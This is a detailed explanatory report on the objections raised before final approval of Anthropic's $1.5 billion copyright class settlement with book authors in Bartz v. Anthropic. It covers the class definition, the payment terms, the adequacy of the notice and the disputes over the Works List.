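# Objections and Open Issues Before Final Approval of Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Settlement With Authors

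## The settlement and what a court must find before approving it

*Bartz v. Anthropic* is a US class action, a lawsuit in which a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Three authors brought it against Anthropic, the company behind the Claude AI models, over books that the company had downloaded from pirate libraries. The two sides agreed in August 2025 to settle for $1.5 billion, but a class settlement binds no class member until a judge approves it. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the US District Court for the Northern District of California heard the case in San Francisco on 14 May 2026. She still had to decide whether the deal was fair to the owners of 482,460 books, what to do about class members who had objected or had asked too late to leave, and how much the lawyers and the named authors should get. On 20 July 2026, in the *Order Granting Final Approval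 of Class Action Settlement* (2026), she approved the settlement, overruled every objection, and cut both the lawyers' fees and the named authors' awards.

### The lawsuit and the fair use ruling

Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in the US District Court for the Northern District of California in August 2024. Judge William Alsup, who had the case first, set out the facts in the court's *Order on Fair Use* (2025). In early 2021 an Anthropic cofounder downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books, and that June he downloaded at least five million copies from Library Genesis, or LibGen. In July 2022 the company downloaded at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror, or PiLiMi. Later it bought millions of print books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Anthropic put all these files in a permanent central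 library, from which engineers picked sets of books for training language models.

US copyright law allows some unlicensed copying as "fair use". A judge weighs the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market. Anthropic argued that training was the only use it had to defend, and that the downloads were a step towards it. Alsup instead judged the copies separately according to their use. He found that training was fair use because it used the books for a radically different purpose, and nobody alleged that Claude had given users infringing copies. He found that scanning a purchased book was also fair, since one digital copy replaced one paper copy. He held that all four factors weighed against fair use for the pirated library copies. He treated the library as a separate use because Anthropic had kept the copies even after deciding not to train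 on them, and he noted that the company could have bought the books. He sent those copies, and the damages for them, to trial.

The authors had lost on training, at least in that court, and only the piracy claims remained to settle. They had not yet won those claims. Only Anthropic had asked for judgment without a trial, so Alsup had to read disputed facts in the authors' favour. A jury would have considered the facts afresh at a trial starting on 1 December 2025.

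### Who is in the class

Alsup certified the class on 17 July 2025, which allowed the named plaintiffs to sue on behalf of all its members. The members are the "beneficial or legal" owners of the exclusive right to reproduce a book that Anthropic downloaded from LibGen or PiLiMi. A publisher that holds the reproduction right under its contract is a legal owner. An author who gave up that right in return for royalties is a beneficial owner, so one book often has two class members.

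The pirate library PiLiMi derives from another, LibGen. Alsup wrote in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification* that third parties copied LibGen and improved on it to make Z-Library. By the time the FBI shut Z-Library down, others had mirrored it as PiLiMi. Books3, the earliest download, is not part of the class definition.

A "book" must have an ISBN, the standard number that publishers use, or an ASIN, Amazon's own identifier. These numbers made it possible to match a downloaded file with a registration at the US Copyright Office, and the registration had to pass two tests of timing:

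- The owner had to register the book within five years of first publication, because courts presume that the facts on such a certificate are true.
- The owner also had to register it before Anthropic downloaded it, or within three months of first publication. This condition opens the way to statutory damages, the sums per work that copyright law fixes within a range and that an owner can win without proving a loss.

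For the second test, the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) treats every book as downloaded on 10 August 2022. A novel published on 1 June 2022 and registered on 20 August would miss that date but still qualify, because it was registered within three months of publication.

The last term is the Works List, which has 482,460 entries, each with its own registration number. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies. According to the Authors Guild, much of the difference comes from duplicates, foreign editions and books whose owners registered them late or never. The July 2025 class definition covered any book that met the criteria, but the settlement limited the class to listed works. Alsup explained in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Memorandum Opinion on Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2025) that, under the earlier definition,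 the owner of a qualifying book missing from the list might never hear of the settlement, and a later court could not tell whether that owner's claim had survived. Under the new wording, the owner of an unlisted book is not paid for it but keeps any claim over it. Many of these owners still objected. For listed books, the parties agreed to treat all the criteria as met, so a claimant has to prove only ownership.

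### Money, files and the release

Anthropic's $1.5 billion covers up to 500,000 works, and Anthropic would have owed $3,000 more for each work it added beyond that number. The final list was below the threshold, so the total remained $1.5 billion, or about $3,109 a work before interest and deductions. Anthropic cannot recover what class members leave unclaimed. The settlement administrator, JND Legal Administration, must distribute any remainder among those who did claim. The money goes to an outside recipient approved by the court only if another round of payments is not feasible. The fund could have returned to Anthropic only if the settlement had collapsed, in which case the authors would have regained their claims.

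The company pays in four instalments.

| Amount | Deadline under the agreement | Calendar date |
|---|---|---|
| $300 million | Five business days after preliminary approval | 2 October 2025 |
| $300 million | Five business days after final approval | 27 July 2026 |
| $450 million plus interest | Twelve months after preliminary approval; if a large financing closes before then, 30 days after that closing or after final approval, whichever is later | 25 September 2026, brought forward to 19 August 2026 |
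| $450 million plus interest | Twenty-four months after preliminary approval, or 30 days after a further large financing | 25 September 2027 at the latest |

A "large financing" is a sale of preferred stock that raises at least $5 billion, and a stock market flotation that raises at least $10 billion has the same effect. Class Counsel, the firms Lieff Cabraser Heimann & Bernstein and Susman Godfrey, reported in the *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2026) that Anthropic had paid the first $300 million and that one large financing had already happened. The July approval therefore made $750 million due within 30 days, some of it five weeks ahead of the September date. Counsel also wrote that a second qualifying financing would bring the last instalment forward, but under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* it does so only if it comes after Anthropic has paid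 the third instalment.

Anthropic owes these sums on schedule even if someone appeals, but class members have to wait longer. JND is to send their payments within 28 days of the Effective Date, which comes only when the time to appeal has run out or any appeals are over. An appeal only about fees or the named authors' awards does not delay that date.

Anthropic must also destroy the files it took from LibGen and PiLiMi, and every copy made from them, within 30 days of final judgment, and certify in writing that it has done so. A legal duty to preserve evidence can delay this. Anthropic can keep its scans of purchased books and its models. It stated in the agreement that no part of the LibGen or PiLiMi datasets was in the training corpus of any commercially released model. Alsup found in the *Order on Fair Use*, however, that the company had trained various models on portions of both collections.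 The two statements can both be true if those models were never commercially released.

In return for payment, class members give Anthropic a release, which is the set of claims they surrender. The release goes beyond piracy and covers Anthropic's past torrenting (downloading through a file-sharing network), scanning, storage and use of the listed books, including their use in training. If an appeals court later decided that training on books is not fair use, class members still could not sue Anthropic for what it did with these works before the cut-off of 25 August 2025, the day the parties signed their first term sheet. The agreement excludes conduct "after" that date, while Alsup wrote "on or after", a difference of one day. Class members keep any claim about later conduct, any past or future claim about the output of AI models, and their claims against other companies. Anthropic gets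 no licence for the future.

### What Rule 23(e) requires

The parties to an ordinary lawsuit can end it by agreement. In a class action, most of the people who lose their claims in a settlement took no part in negotiating it. The defendant wants the broadest release it can get for its money. The class lawyers take their fee from the settlement fund and risk getting nothing if they lose at trial. Once they have signed, neither side has much reason to tell the judge what is wrong with the deal, so Rule 23(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure makes the judge responsible for protecting the absent class members.

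The judge does this in two rounds. At preliminary approval the court asks whether it will likely be able to approve the deal, and if so it orders notice to the class. Owners then had until 9 February 2026 to object or opt out and until 30 March to claim. After that came the hearing and the ruling. To approve, the court has to find the settlement "fair, reasonable, and adequate", and the rule breaks this down into four findings:

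- The class representatives and Class Counsel represented the class adequately.
- The two sides negotiated at arm's length.
- The relief is adequate.
- The settlement treats class members equitably relative to each other.

Judges in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals region that includes California, also weigh factors from their own case law. They look at the strength of the plaintiffs' case, the cost and risk of continuing the lawsuit, the chance that the class would lose its certification before the end of a trial, how much evidence the lawyers had seen when they settled, and how class members reacted. They also check for signs of collusion, such as leftover money that goes back to the defendant or a defendant's promise not to contest the class lawyers' fee, neither of which was present here.

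None of these findings concerns whether the authors could have had a better deal, and the judge has limited room to improve one. Had Martínez-Olguín refused approval in any material respect, either side could have withdrawn and the case would have headed back to trial. But the parties had agreed in advance that a cut to fees or awards would not undo the settlement, so she could reduce both in July without putting the payments to authors at risk.

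A novelist with one book on the Works List who thinks $3,000 is too little for it can still file a claim and accept her share. She can also file an objection, a written argument to the judge against approving the deal as proposed. An objector stays in the class and can file a claim too, but if the judge approves the deal anyway, it binds her like everyone else in the class. Or she can opt out, which means she leaves the class, receives nothing from the settlement and may sue Anthropic herself. If she opts out, she loses the right to object and removes the book from the settlement for her publisher as well. AAP's press release about the settlement, *Authors, Publishers, and Copyright Owners May Benefit*, described this option as excluding "Yourself and All Rightsholders". If she does nothing, she still gives up her legal claim against Anthropic and may not be paid.

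### From Judge Alsup to Judge Martínez-Olguín

Alsup initially disliked the settlement. At a hearing on 8 September 2025, he said he felt "misled" and worried that the lawyers would force a deal "down the throat of authors", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Judge Blasts $1.5 Billion AI Copyright Settlement* (2025). He said he would see whether he could "hold my nose and approve it", according to Claims Journal's *Judge Skewers $1.5B Anthropic Settlement With Authors in AI Training Case* (2025). Much of his complaint was that the lawyers had no final Works List or finished claim form, and that it was unclear how authors and publishers would split the money. He postponed his decision and sent the parties 34 questions, which they answered in 53 pages.

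On 25 September he gave preliminary approval and called the deal fair. In his written opinion, issued in October, he judged the authors' case on the downloading to be strong but not certain to win. He remained concerned that none of the class representatives was a publisher, and he expected any problem this caused to surface through the claims and objections.

Judge Alsup left the case before final approval. He had said in May 2025 that he would probably take inactive status by the end of the year, and according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Overseeing Biggest Tech, Trump Cases Plans to Go Inactive* (2025), that was why he let the two sides start settlement talks early. The court randomly reassigned the case in late December. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *As Judge Alsup retires, Bartz v. Anthropic reassigned to Judge Martínez-Olguín* (2025) reproduced the order, which cancelled every scheduled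 hearing, and noted that the new judge had earlier presided over a suit by book authors against OpenAI. Martínez-Olguín therefore had to make the final findings on a record built under another judge. In her July ruling, she relied on Alsup's October opinion for several of them, including the strength of the authors' case, the absence of collusion and the limits of the release.

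## How the objections reached the court and what the judge asked for in May 2026

When Martínez-Olguín took over the case at the end of December 2025, class members still had time to object. Some of their letters were filed under seal. Court staff entered others on the docket, the court's register of filings, only after a delay, and a few had gone to the wrong address. Most of the missing letters did not appear on the docket until April, and the judge had to postpone the hearing to allow time for them.

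### A deadline that moved twice

The original deadline for objecting or opting out was 15 January 2026. The court approved the two sides' agreement to extend it to 29 January, according to *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2026), a post by Authors Alliance, a non-profit group for authors. At her first hearing in the case, on 22 January, Judge Martínez-Olguín said that class members had not had sufficient notice of the new date, according to Daily Journal's *Judge allows Anthropic author settlement to proceed after case reassignment* (2026). Authors who thought the deadline was still 15 January had no reason to object or opt out after that date.

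Class Counsel opposed a second extension. They called the class "well-informed", said that several people had phoned since 15 January wanting to opt out, and suggested that the judge handle any confusion case by case. The judge moved the deadline to 9 February anyway.

She also had to reschedule the final approval hearing, which Alsup had set for 23 April but which had dropped off the calendar. In the *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026) of 15 January, the plaintiffs asked her to restore that date. At the January hearing she told the lawyers that she might want outside help with a docket of this size, though Class Counsel thought it unnecessary. She also rebuked both sides for ignoring an order to notify her again of pending motions, and told them to "just read the orders".

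### Sealed letters and missing ones

Class Counsel asked for final approval on 19 March, for a hearing on 23 April. Their *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* summarised the objections, but class members could not read many of the originals. The clerk had sealed these without a formal request from the objectors, according to Class Counsel's *[Proposed] Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). Class Counsel filed a first version of this order for the judge to sign in March and a revised one, with the changes marked, on 30 April.

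Lea Victoria Bishop, a law professor who had objected in January or early February, asked the court on 2 April to unseal all the objections, including hers. She also asked to speak for fifteen minutes at the hearing and to use visual aids. In *Objection to Motion for Final Approval*, a second objection dated the same day, Bishop (2026) asked the judge to suspend Class Counsel from representing authors until an ethics investigation was over. She wanted the court to withhold final approval of the $1.5 billion deal while it decided who belonged in the class, but she did not want the deal rejected.

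The judge replied on 8 April in the two-page U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order* (2026). Class Counsel had not opposed unsealing, and she granted it. She refused Bishop's request to speak because Bishop was not a class member. She then disclosed that the court had found more objections, which it had received earlier in the year and not yet docketed. To allow time for processing them she moved the hearing to 14 May, and she gave Class Counsel two tasks:

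- By 10 April they had to file publicly any objection they had received that was not yet on the docket.
- By 30 April they had to file a revised proposed order that dealt with the additional objections, with the changes marked.

Unsealing went slowly. Two days after the order, most of the letters were not yet on the docket, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), an update from a blog that warns writers about scams. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) first reported that the unsealing was complete, then added a correction that at least six of the listed objections still appeared to be sealed on 20 April, for no clear reason. One of these was Bishop's own first objection, which had become readable by the day of the hearing, when Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Fairness Hearing* (2026) quoted from it.

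Class members could therefore see other authors' objections before the judge ruled on the settlement, but too late to help them decide whether to opt out or file a claim, because both deadlines had already passed.

### How many people objected

The number mattered because judges treat a low count of objections as a sign that the class is satisfied. Class Counsel quoted Martínez-Olguín's own January 2026 ruling that few objections raise "a strong presumption" in a settlement's favour. They also cited a Ninth Circuit case in which a settlement stood despite 45 objections in a class of 90,000. Objections to the Anthropic settlement were proportionally fewer. JND had found contact details for 594,945 potential class members, and even the highest count of objections comes to about one for every 11,000 of them.

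Class Counsel counted 41 objections in March and 52 on 30 April. Courthouse News' *Authors, publishers near final approval of $1.5 billion Anthropic copyright settlement* reported 53 from the hearing, and the final approval order by the US District Court for the Northern District of California has 54. These figures are consistent. Class Counsel counted people, not documents, so Bishop's two objections counted as one. Between March and the end of April they added eleven people, eight of whom had filings entered on the docket in the eight days after the April order. The July order names Srinivasan and Donald Passman, who do not appear in the April draft and would bring the total to 54. Passman wrote only on 30 June, which would explain why the figure at the hearing was 53. Counting documents gives a higher number because several people sent second letters or replies, and the July order's main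 list of overruled filings has 66 entries.

None of these totals counts only class members who opposed the deal. Class Counsel said in March that only 32 of the 41 were in the class and that some of the letters supported the settlement. The July order lists three supporters, including Miles, who had attached a condition about lawyers' fees. Two others, the Mexican novelist Laura Esquivel and her nephew and co-author Jordi Castells, had filed "objections" mainly to ask for permission to opt out late. The number of opponents inside the class was therefore lower than the order's total of 54, but the exact number is unclear because the order does not separate class members from outsiders.

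### Late, misdirected or from outside the class

Class Counsel had two arguments for disposing of objections without reaching their substance.

One was procedural. The notice had told class members to send objections to the court by the deadline, and the 30 April draft listed people who had not done so. Ifeld, writing on behalf of the publishers Watkins Media and Collective Ink, and an objector named Johnson had emailed the settlement administrator instead. Michelle Willingham Leonard wrote on 1 April and the novelist Victoria Pinder on 9 April, both about two months late, and Pinder had not sent hers to the court either. Bishop's second objection was also late. Class Counsel had also received a letter from Robert Jacobson but did not at first put it on the docket, and the marked-up draft contains a sentence calling the letter invalid because it was not on the docket.

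Martínez-Olguín rejected this argument in a footnote to the July order. She declined to overrule on procedural grounds any objection docketed by 14 May, because the court had been slow to docket some of them and Class Counsel had known of others but "elected not to file them". The second reason fits Jacobson's letter exactly. Neither reason explains well why Leonard and Pinder should benefit, given when they wrote, but she drew no distinctions. She then overruled all these objections on other grounds, so their writers gained only her consideration of what they had said. Passman objected after 14 May, in case she refused to let him opt out, and his objection failed because it was late.

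Class Counsel also argued that the owners of unlisted books lacked standing, which requires a person who asks a court for something to have a stake in the dispute. The settlement does not change these owners' legal position, so it does not injure them, and federal courts in California have repeatedly refused to hear objections from people outside a class. The judge had already accepted this argument in April, when she denied Bishop's request to speak. In July she struck every objection by a non-member on the same ground.

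The rule is hard on people who object to being left out of the class. Bishop had described herself as an "improperly excluded class member", but the court would not hear her challenge to the exclusion because she was not in the class. Class Counsel replied that people outside the class lose nothing because they can still sue Anthropic. That is correct, but less reassuring for an owner who never registered a book and so cannot claim statutory damages.

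Besides relying on standing, Martínez-Olguín gave reasons on the merits for overruling the requests to add books. Class Counsel's April draft would have struck Bishop's complaint about the special master, but the judge overruled that complaint together with a similar one. Her order states that no objection challenged the adequacy of the class representatives, although Bishop had done so, according to Class Counsel's own summary in March. The statement is accurate only if objections from outside the class do not count.

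### The hearing on 14 May

Several objectors answered the April draft in writing before the hearing. Pinder complained that the draft avoided her point about group registration, in which a single copyright registration covers several works. The draft said only that any author can register books individually. Chinonto Chakanga disputed Class Counsel's reading of Alsup's earlier orders on the notice, and Esquivel said Class Counsel had invented a new condition for opting out, as Authors Alliance reported on the morning of the hearing.

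In court, Justin Nelson of Susman Godfrey, speaking for the class, said the reasons to approve the deal "have only gotten stronger". Class members had by then claimed 92.77 per cent of the listed works. He noted that many objectors wanted more of their books included and took this as evidence that the settlement was attractive, as Class Counsel had in March. The argument supports the view that $3,000 was worth having, but it is irrelevant to whether the list was drawn up fairly, and Martínez-Olguín did not use it in her ruling.

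Seven objectors then had two minutes each and the lawyer James Bartolomei had five, so opponents of the settlement spoke for about nineteen minutes in all. Stacy Werner, Pinder, Matthew Chase, Natasha Grace and George Tombs mainly raised problems with works that the list left out or counted together. Jacobson and Ramsey Hootman spoke about the money. Bartolomei, who had represented two objectors in March and now appeared for four, asked for another 35 days for opting out because he thought the settlement website had not given authors the documents they needed.

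Class Counsel had argued in March that Chase and Grace lacked standing to complain about unlisted books. The judge let both speak, although she had refused to hear Bishop on the ground of standing.

Her own questions were mostly about money. The fullest account is the second of two posts called Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Fairness Hearing* (2026), published that evening. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Final Approval of Class Settlement Hearing in Bartz v. Anthropic recap* (2026) adds the last point below:

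- **Service awards:** why should the three named plaintiffs get $50,000 each?
- **Cost reserve:** why set money aside for future expenses, outside the court's view, instead of seeking reimbursement?
- **Fees:** which three Ninth Circuit cases best supported a fee of this size?
- **Multiplier:** what justified a fee of 6.92 times the value of the lawyers' hours?
- **Objections:** what was Class Counsel's direct answer to the points that objectors said they had avoided?

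The judge did not rule from the bench. According to Courthouse News, she said she would ask the parties for a brief submission to "help keep this moving".

### The written order and the filings that followed

The order came the same day, and Chat GPT Is Eating the World reproduced its text. It had three parts:

- Class Counsel had to file a revised proposed order by 21 May, "substantively addressing objections", with the changes from the 30 April draft marked.
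- Anthropic could file up to two pages by the same date on why the court should not honour late opt-outs.
- The court needed nothing more from the objectors and would not consider anything further from them.

The order required Class Counsel to file a better answer to the objections and made no request about fees. Brittain (2026), in *US judge considers Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of authors' lawsuit*, reported for Reuters that the judge had held back approval and asked for more detail on issues including lawyers' fees and the payments to lead plaintiffs. That fairly describes her questions in the courtroom, but a reader could wrongly conclude that Class Counsel now owed her new evidence about money. For the fee itself, the July order relies on figures that Class Counsel had filed by March and a statement they made at the hearing about the multiplier in another case.

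Her instructions favoured the lawyers in one respect. Class Counsel got a third attempt at writing the reasons for overruling the objections, and the objectors could not respond to it. US judges often ask the parties for draft rulings, and a judge who signs one is responsible for every word, whoever wrote it. Still, the July order keeps the structure of Class Counsel's April draft and many of its sentences. The main differences are these:

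| Issue | Class Counsel's draft, 30 April | Order, 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| Objections sent late or to the wrong place | Overruled as defective | Considered if docketed by 14 May |
| Court papers sealed until 21 January, and documents missing from the settlement website | No specific answer | The main rulings were on the court's website and gave authors enough information |
| Group registrations | Authors can register each book individually | That answer is gone; only works on the list are in the class |
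| Late opt-outs by Esquivel and Castells | Denied, with leave to try again | Allowed |
| Fee and named authors' awards | 12.5 per cent of the fund; $50,000 each | About 6.8 per cent; $15,000 each |

The passage on sealed papers and the website answers the point Bartolomei had pressed at the hearing. The passage on group registrations is less complete. It says that unlisted works are outside the class, but four of Pinder's novels were already on the Works List under one number, and she wanted the settlement to count them separately.

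Some of the new wording may have come from Class Counsel's later drafts. The July order cites one of these, a "second supplemental proposed order" filed as docket number 672, without giving its date. It cites the draft only to show that four more people had made late opt-out requests since 19 March, bringing the total to nine.

More such requests followed. On 17 June a group of 100 authors, estates and publishers sued Anthropic separately, and some of them still needed Martínez-Olguín's permission to leave the class, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update*. Passman filed his request on 30 June, and the settlement administrator answered with a sworn statement listing the three notices she had mailed to him. Little else happened on the docket between the hearing and the ruling 67 days later.

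## Whether the notice told authors enough to choose

A class settlement binds members who do nothing. An author who never heard of this one, or heard only that money was available, lost the right to sue Anthropic, just like an author who read every document and decided to stay in the class. Rule 23 therefore requires the best practicable notice, and a judge has to approve the wording. Four objectors, Chinonto Chakanga, Brenda Hampton, Stacy Werner and one named Story, argued that this notice was inadequate.

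### Reaching books and reaching people

Anthropic had no list of the people whose books it had downloaded. The Works List had to double as a contact sheet, as Alsup's October opinion explained, and JND found addresses for the owners through authors' groups, more than 170 publishers, the Copyright Office, commercial data and web searches. The final approval order by the US District Court for the Northern District of California gives these results:

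| | Potential class members | Works they account for |
|---|---|---|
| JND found an address and sent notice | 594,945 | 482,374 (99.98 per cent) |
| The notice did not come back as undeliverable | 506,194 | 480,114 (99.5 per cent) |

The 99.5 per cent figure is the share of books covered by the notice. The share of people is about 85 per cent, because notices to some 88,750 of the 594,945 people JND could identify came back. The share of books can be higher because a book counts as covered even if the letter reached its publisher but not its author. The 85 per cent figure also leaves out anyone JND could not identify and includes people who may not have read the notice. According to Class Counsel's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement*, about one in six of the 419,985 letters came back, compared with roughly one in thirteen of the 293,515 emails, and JND had posted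 9,394 letters again by 19 March.

In their draft order of 30 April, Class Counsel wrote that "at least 99.5 percent" of potential class members had been sent a deliverable notice, but that figure was the share of works, not people. Martínez-Olguín corrected the error in July. She then found that the notice's reach was within the 70 to 95 per cent that the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, considers reasonable. The figure for people is within that range and the figure for works exceeds it, so the notice meets the benchmark on either measure.

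JND also sent a press release to about 5,000 media outlets and bought more than 100 million online ad impressions. By 19 March the settlement website had received over a million unique visitors, but nobody can say how many of them owned rights to a listed book. Laura Esquivel, who lives in Mexico, complained that there was no notice in Spanish.

Owners whom JND had missed could still learn of the settlement through a co-owner's claim, because the claim form asks for the other owners and JND then notifies them. This helped owners get paid more than it helped them opt out, because many claims came after the opt-out deadline. The number of claimed works rose from 264,809 to 440,490 between 19 March and 16 April, and the deadline had passed more than five weeks before that period began.

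### What Alsup found wrong in November 2025

Class members received a corrected version of the notice. On 7 November, before JND had sent any letters or emails, Alsup (2025) criticised Class Counsel in *Order on Status Report re Changes to Class Notice and Special Master* for rewriting the long notice and publishing it on the website without his approval. One new answer warned that anyone who missed the claim deadline would be bound by the way others divided the money. Alsup struck it out, partly because it might push an owner into claiming when she would rather opt out. He ordered the lawyers to take that version down and propose a remedy for people who had already relied on it.

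Eleven days later Alsup found that they still had not made some of the changes he had ordered. The long notice required people leaving the class to identify their works and their interest in them, but did not ask the same of people who wanted to rejoin. This made it "hard to get out but easy to get back in", Alsup (2025) wrote in *Further Order on Status Report re Changes to Class Notice*, and contradicted the settlement agreement. He also blocked the proposed email because it did not give "equal dignity" to claiming and opting out.

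In his harshest criticism, on 20 November, Alsup (2025) concluded in *Third Order on Status Report re Class Notice* that the whole process was "steered toward submitting claims and steered away from opting out". The website had a prominent button for filing a claim but none for opting out, and it lacked the electronic opt-out form that the notice plan had promised. The draft email put a claim number before the greeting. People could also reach the claim form through a direct link, and Alsup thought some would probably complete it without realising they could opt out.

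He ordered Class Counsel to disable the claim form immediately and gave them until 7:30 a.m. on 25 November to rebuild the site. Equal dignity now had a practical meaning:

- Any button for filing a claim needed an opt-out button near it.
- If claimants had an electronic form with their details already filled in, people who wanted to leave had to have one too.
- The site had to explain all four options (claim, opt out, object or do nothing) before it offered a link to any of them, and had to advise people to read the full notice first.
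- Neither claiming nor opting out could appear in the main menu, which had to lead to a single page about all four options.

In *Bartz Response to opt out information* (2025), Class Counsel defended the early opening of the claim form by pointing out that the approved plan made it available as soon as the website went live, before direct notice was complete, and that JND had also been accepting opt-outs. This is a fair answer about timing, but it does not excuse the missing button. The plan called for the site to open within a week of preliminary approval, so the version without the button may have been collecting claims for about seven weeks.

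The damage was limited because Alsup did not allow the email to go out until the website complied. People who had claimed early could still learn about opting out from the letter or email that followed, with more than a month left to act. Alsup had also ordered a warning at the top of the long notice that some answers on the website had changed, but the warning did not mention that the site had lacked a way to opt out.

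### Whether the corrected notice still steered people

Hampton and Chakanga filed nearly identical objections in January through the same lawyer, James Bartolomei. They called the notice "a tool of suppression" that hid what authors' claims might be worth. His press release, *Authors File Objections to Anthropic Book Settlement Citing Misleading Notice* (EIN Presswire, 2026), described the choice put to authors as a "false binary" between taking the payment and opting out to "get nothing". Hampton, who has 25 books in the case, could expect about $75,000 from the settlement. If she sued alone and a jury found wilful infringement of every book, the theoretical maximum would be $3.75 million. The objectors wanted a new, neutral notice that made this alternative clear.

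Class Counsel replied that page 6 of the notice gave the range of statutory damages, from $200 to $150,000 a work. They also defended the sentence about getting nothing, which in full says that owners who opt out "will not receive any payment from the Settlement for that work". That sentence is accurate and would mislead only a reader who missed the separate statement that people who opt out keep the right to sue. At the bottom of the damages range, Hampton's 25 books would bring her $5,000, so a notice that advertised the $3.75 million maximum without that figure would have steered people toward opting out.

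Chakanga made a better argument in a reply filed before the May hearing and summarised by Authors Alliance. Class Counsel were relying on Alsup's November orders as proof that the notice was fair. Chakanga answered that Alsup had recorded in those orders that the process had been unfair, and had "commanded" equal dignity without finding that class members got it.

As a reading of the orders, this is correct. Alsup did not ask to inspect the rebuilt website. As for the long notice, Alsup (2025), in *Order on Joint Motion to Extend the Notice Deadline*, wrote that the court "does not need to nor want to see the notice again" and told Class Counsel to make the changes and send it. Class Counsel had left earlier corrections undone, so his silence afterwards is weak evidence that they made all of these. The April draft nevertheless stated that the notice "gave 'equal dignity'" to both options,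 citing one passage in which Alsup had found equal dignity missing from the email and another in which he had ordered it for the website.

Martínez-Olguín did not adopt that claim and wrote only that the notice "gave the options of filing a claim and opting out". She overruled the steering objection because the court had reviewed the notice in detail several times and had given Class Counsel "precise directives to be followed". Elsewhere she found in general terms that JND had carried out the notice plan sufficiently, but she did not check each item on Alsup's list against the finished site and email.

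Still, the lack of verification does not show that the correction failed. To win on this point, Chakanga needed some sign that the steering had continued after 25 November, such as a missing button or a defective form, but the reply, as Authors Alliance described it, relied on the wording of the orders. Only 350 valid opt-out requests, covering 1,802 works, arrived on time. That number could be low because authors liked the deal or because they had not understood the alternative, so it does not settle the matter either. Class Counsel noted that outside firms had spent heavily on soliciting opt-outs, so some authors heard about that option from people with an interest in promoting it. Alsup had also been wary of such solicitation, and in November he urged anyone tempted by an offer to study the firm's record in court.

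Werner's narrower complaint was that the settlement papers did not explain how to file an objection electronically. Class Counsel answered that the court accepts paper filings and that many people without lawyers had managed to object. The July order's ruling on notice does not discuss Werner's complaint, and it lists Story's objection without describing it separately.

### Sealed records and a missing ruling

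Chakanga and Hampton also argued that authors had too little time to review the evidence. Thousands of pages from the fair use and class certification disputes, including expert declarations, stayed sealed until 21 January 2026, eight days before the opt-out deadline then in force and 19 days before the final one. Bartolomei's clients believed this material helped show wilful infringement, which the highest awards require.

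Bartolomei wanted the settlement website to include Alsup's fair use order and the underlying briefs, according to Authors Alliance. At the May hearing, he argued that authors needed the ruling to understand what Anthropic could still be liable for. He also requested 35 extra days at the hearing, fewer than the 60 or more he had sought for Chakanga in January.

Class Counsel's main answer was that authors had 56 days of direct notice, 45 under the original plan and 11 from the last extension, while the district's guidance for class settlements calls for at least 35 days to opt out or object. Counting back from 9 February, the period began on 15 December. The total includes the 11 days from an extension that Class Counsel had opposed. It also overstates the time authors knew they had. Someone who received the notice on 15 December and believed that the deadline was 15 January would have planned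 around 31 days, most of them over the holidays.

Chakanga supported the holiday point by citing a Ninth Circuit decision of 28 January, in which the court objected to short deadlines at Christmas. Recruiters at TEKsystems, a staffing company, had sued over unpaid overtime. On 19 December 2023, while a judge was considering whether to certify the class, the company emailed the recruiters a new agreement that required them to arbitrate disputes individually. Anyone who kept working there into January would drop out of the lawsuit unless they returned a form by 9 January. In its emails, the company disparaged class actions, gave inconsistent instructions, and implied that workers would have to pay for their own legal advice. Writing for the court in *Avery v. TEKsystems, Inc*, Koh (2026) held that a trial judge may refuse to enforce an agreement obtained this way.

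*Avery* gives Chakanga limited support. Koh did treat the 13 days over the holidays as having "added to the confusion", and she accepted that a judge can find a message misleading from its text, without testimony from confused readers. The trial judge had also faulted TEKsystems for not giving workers the class certification papers, which resembles Bartolomei's complaint about the website. But the holding concerned emails that a defendant sent without court approval, not sealed records. TEKsystems had also reversed the normal rule by making people act to stay in the class, whereas Anthropic's settlement followed that rule. The decision confirms that judges can intervene, but it does not require a second opt-out period whenever a notice runs through December.

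Martínez-Olguín did not mention *Avery* in her ruling on notice. She accepted that some filings had been sealed until 21 January and that the fair use order was not on the settlement website, but she found that neither fact had unreasonably shortened the notice period. She wrote that the class certification order, the fair use order and the preliminary approval opinion were all on the court's website and gave class members an "ample factual basis" for a decision. She refused to reopen the opt-out period.

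Her reasoning is stronger on what authors could find out than on how easily they could find it. The letters directed people to the settlement website, and authors without lawyers had little reason to search the court's website. But according to Class Counsel, the settlement website included the preliminary approval opinion, which gave Alsup's view of the authors' chances and the full range of damages. Authors who read it had most of what they needed to compare $3,000 with a lawsuit. They would still have lacked the sealed evidence on wilfulness, which bore on how likely a jury was to award anything near $150,000, and they had at most 19 days to find and consider that evidence.

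## Books left off the list and books counted together

JND sent its letters to owners of books on the Works List. Most of the books that Anthropic had downloaded were not on it, and their owners could claim nothing for them. These omissions were the most common subject of the objections. In the final approval order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Martínez-Olguín listed 29 people and companies, of the 54 who wrote in, who had complained about the list or the class definition. Most wanted books added, but the novelist Victoria Pinder had several novels on the list that were counted as one.

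### From seven million files to 482,460 works

Anthropic gave Class Counsel all of the roughly seven million files it had taken from LibGen and PiLiMi. The October 2025 version of the long notice, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of $1.5 Billion Proposed Class Action Settlement*, explained how these were narrowed to the finished list. About three million were duplicates. Of the roughly four million different works left, 2.5 million were in languages other than English, and most of those had no US copyright registration. Many of the 1.5 million English works were also unregistered, and others were registered too late. Class Counsel also dropped files that were empty, corrupted or incomplete. The finished list covers about 12 per cent of the different works Anthropic downloaded.

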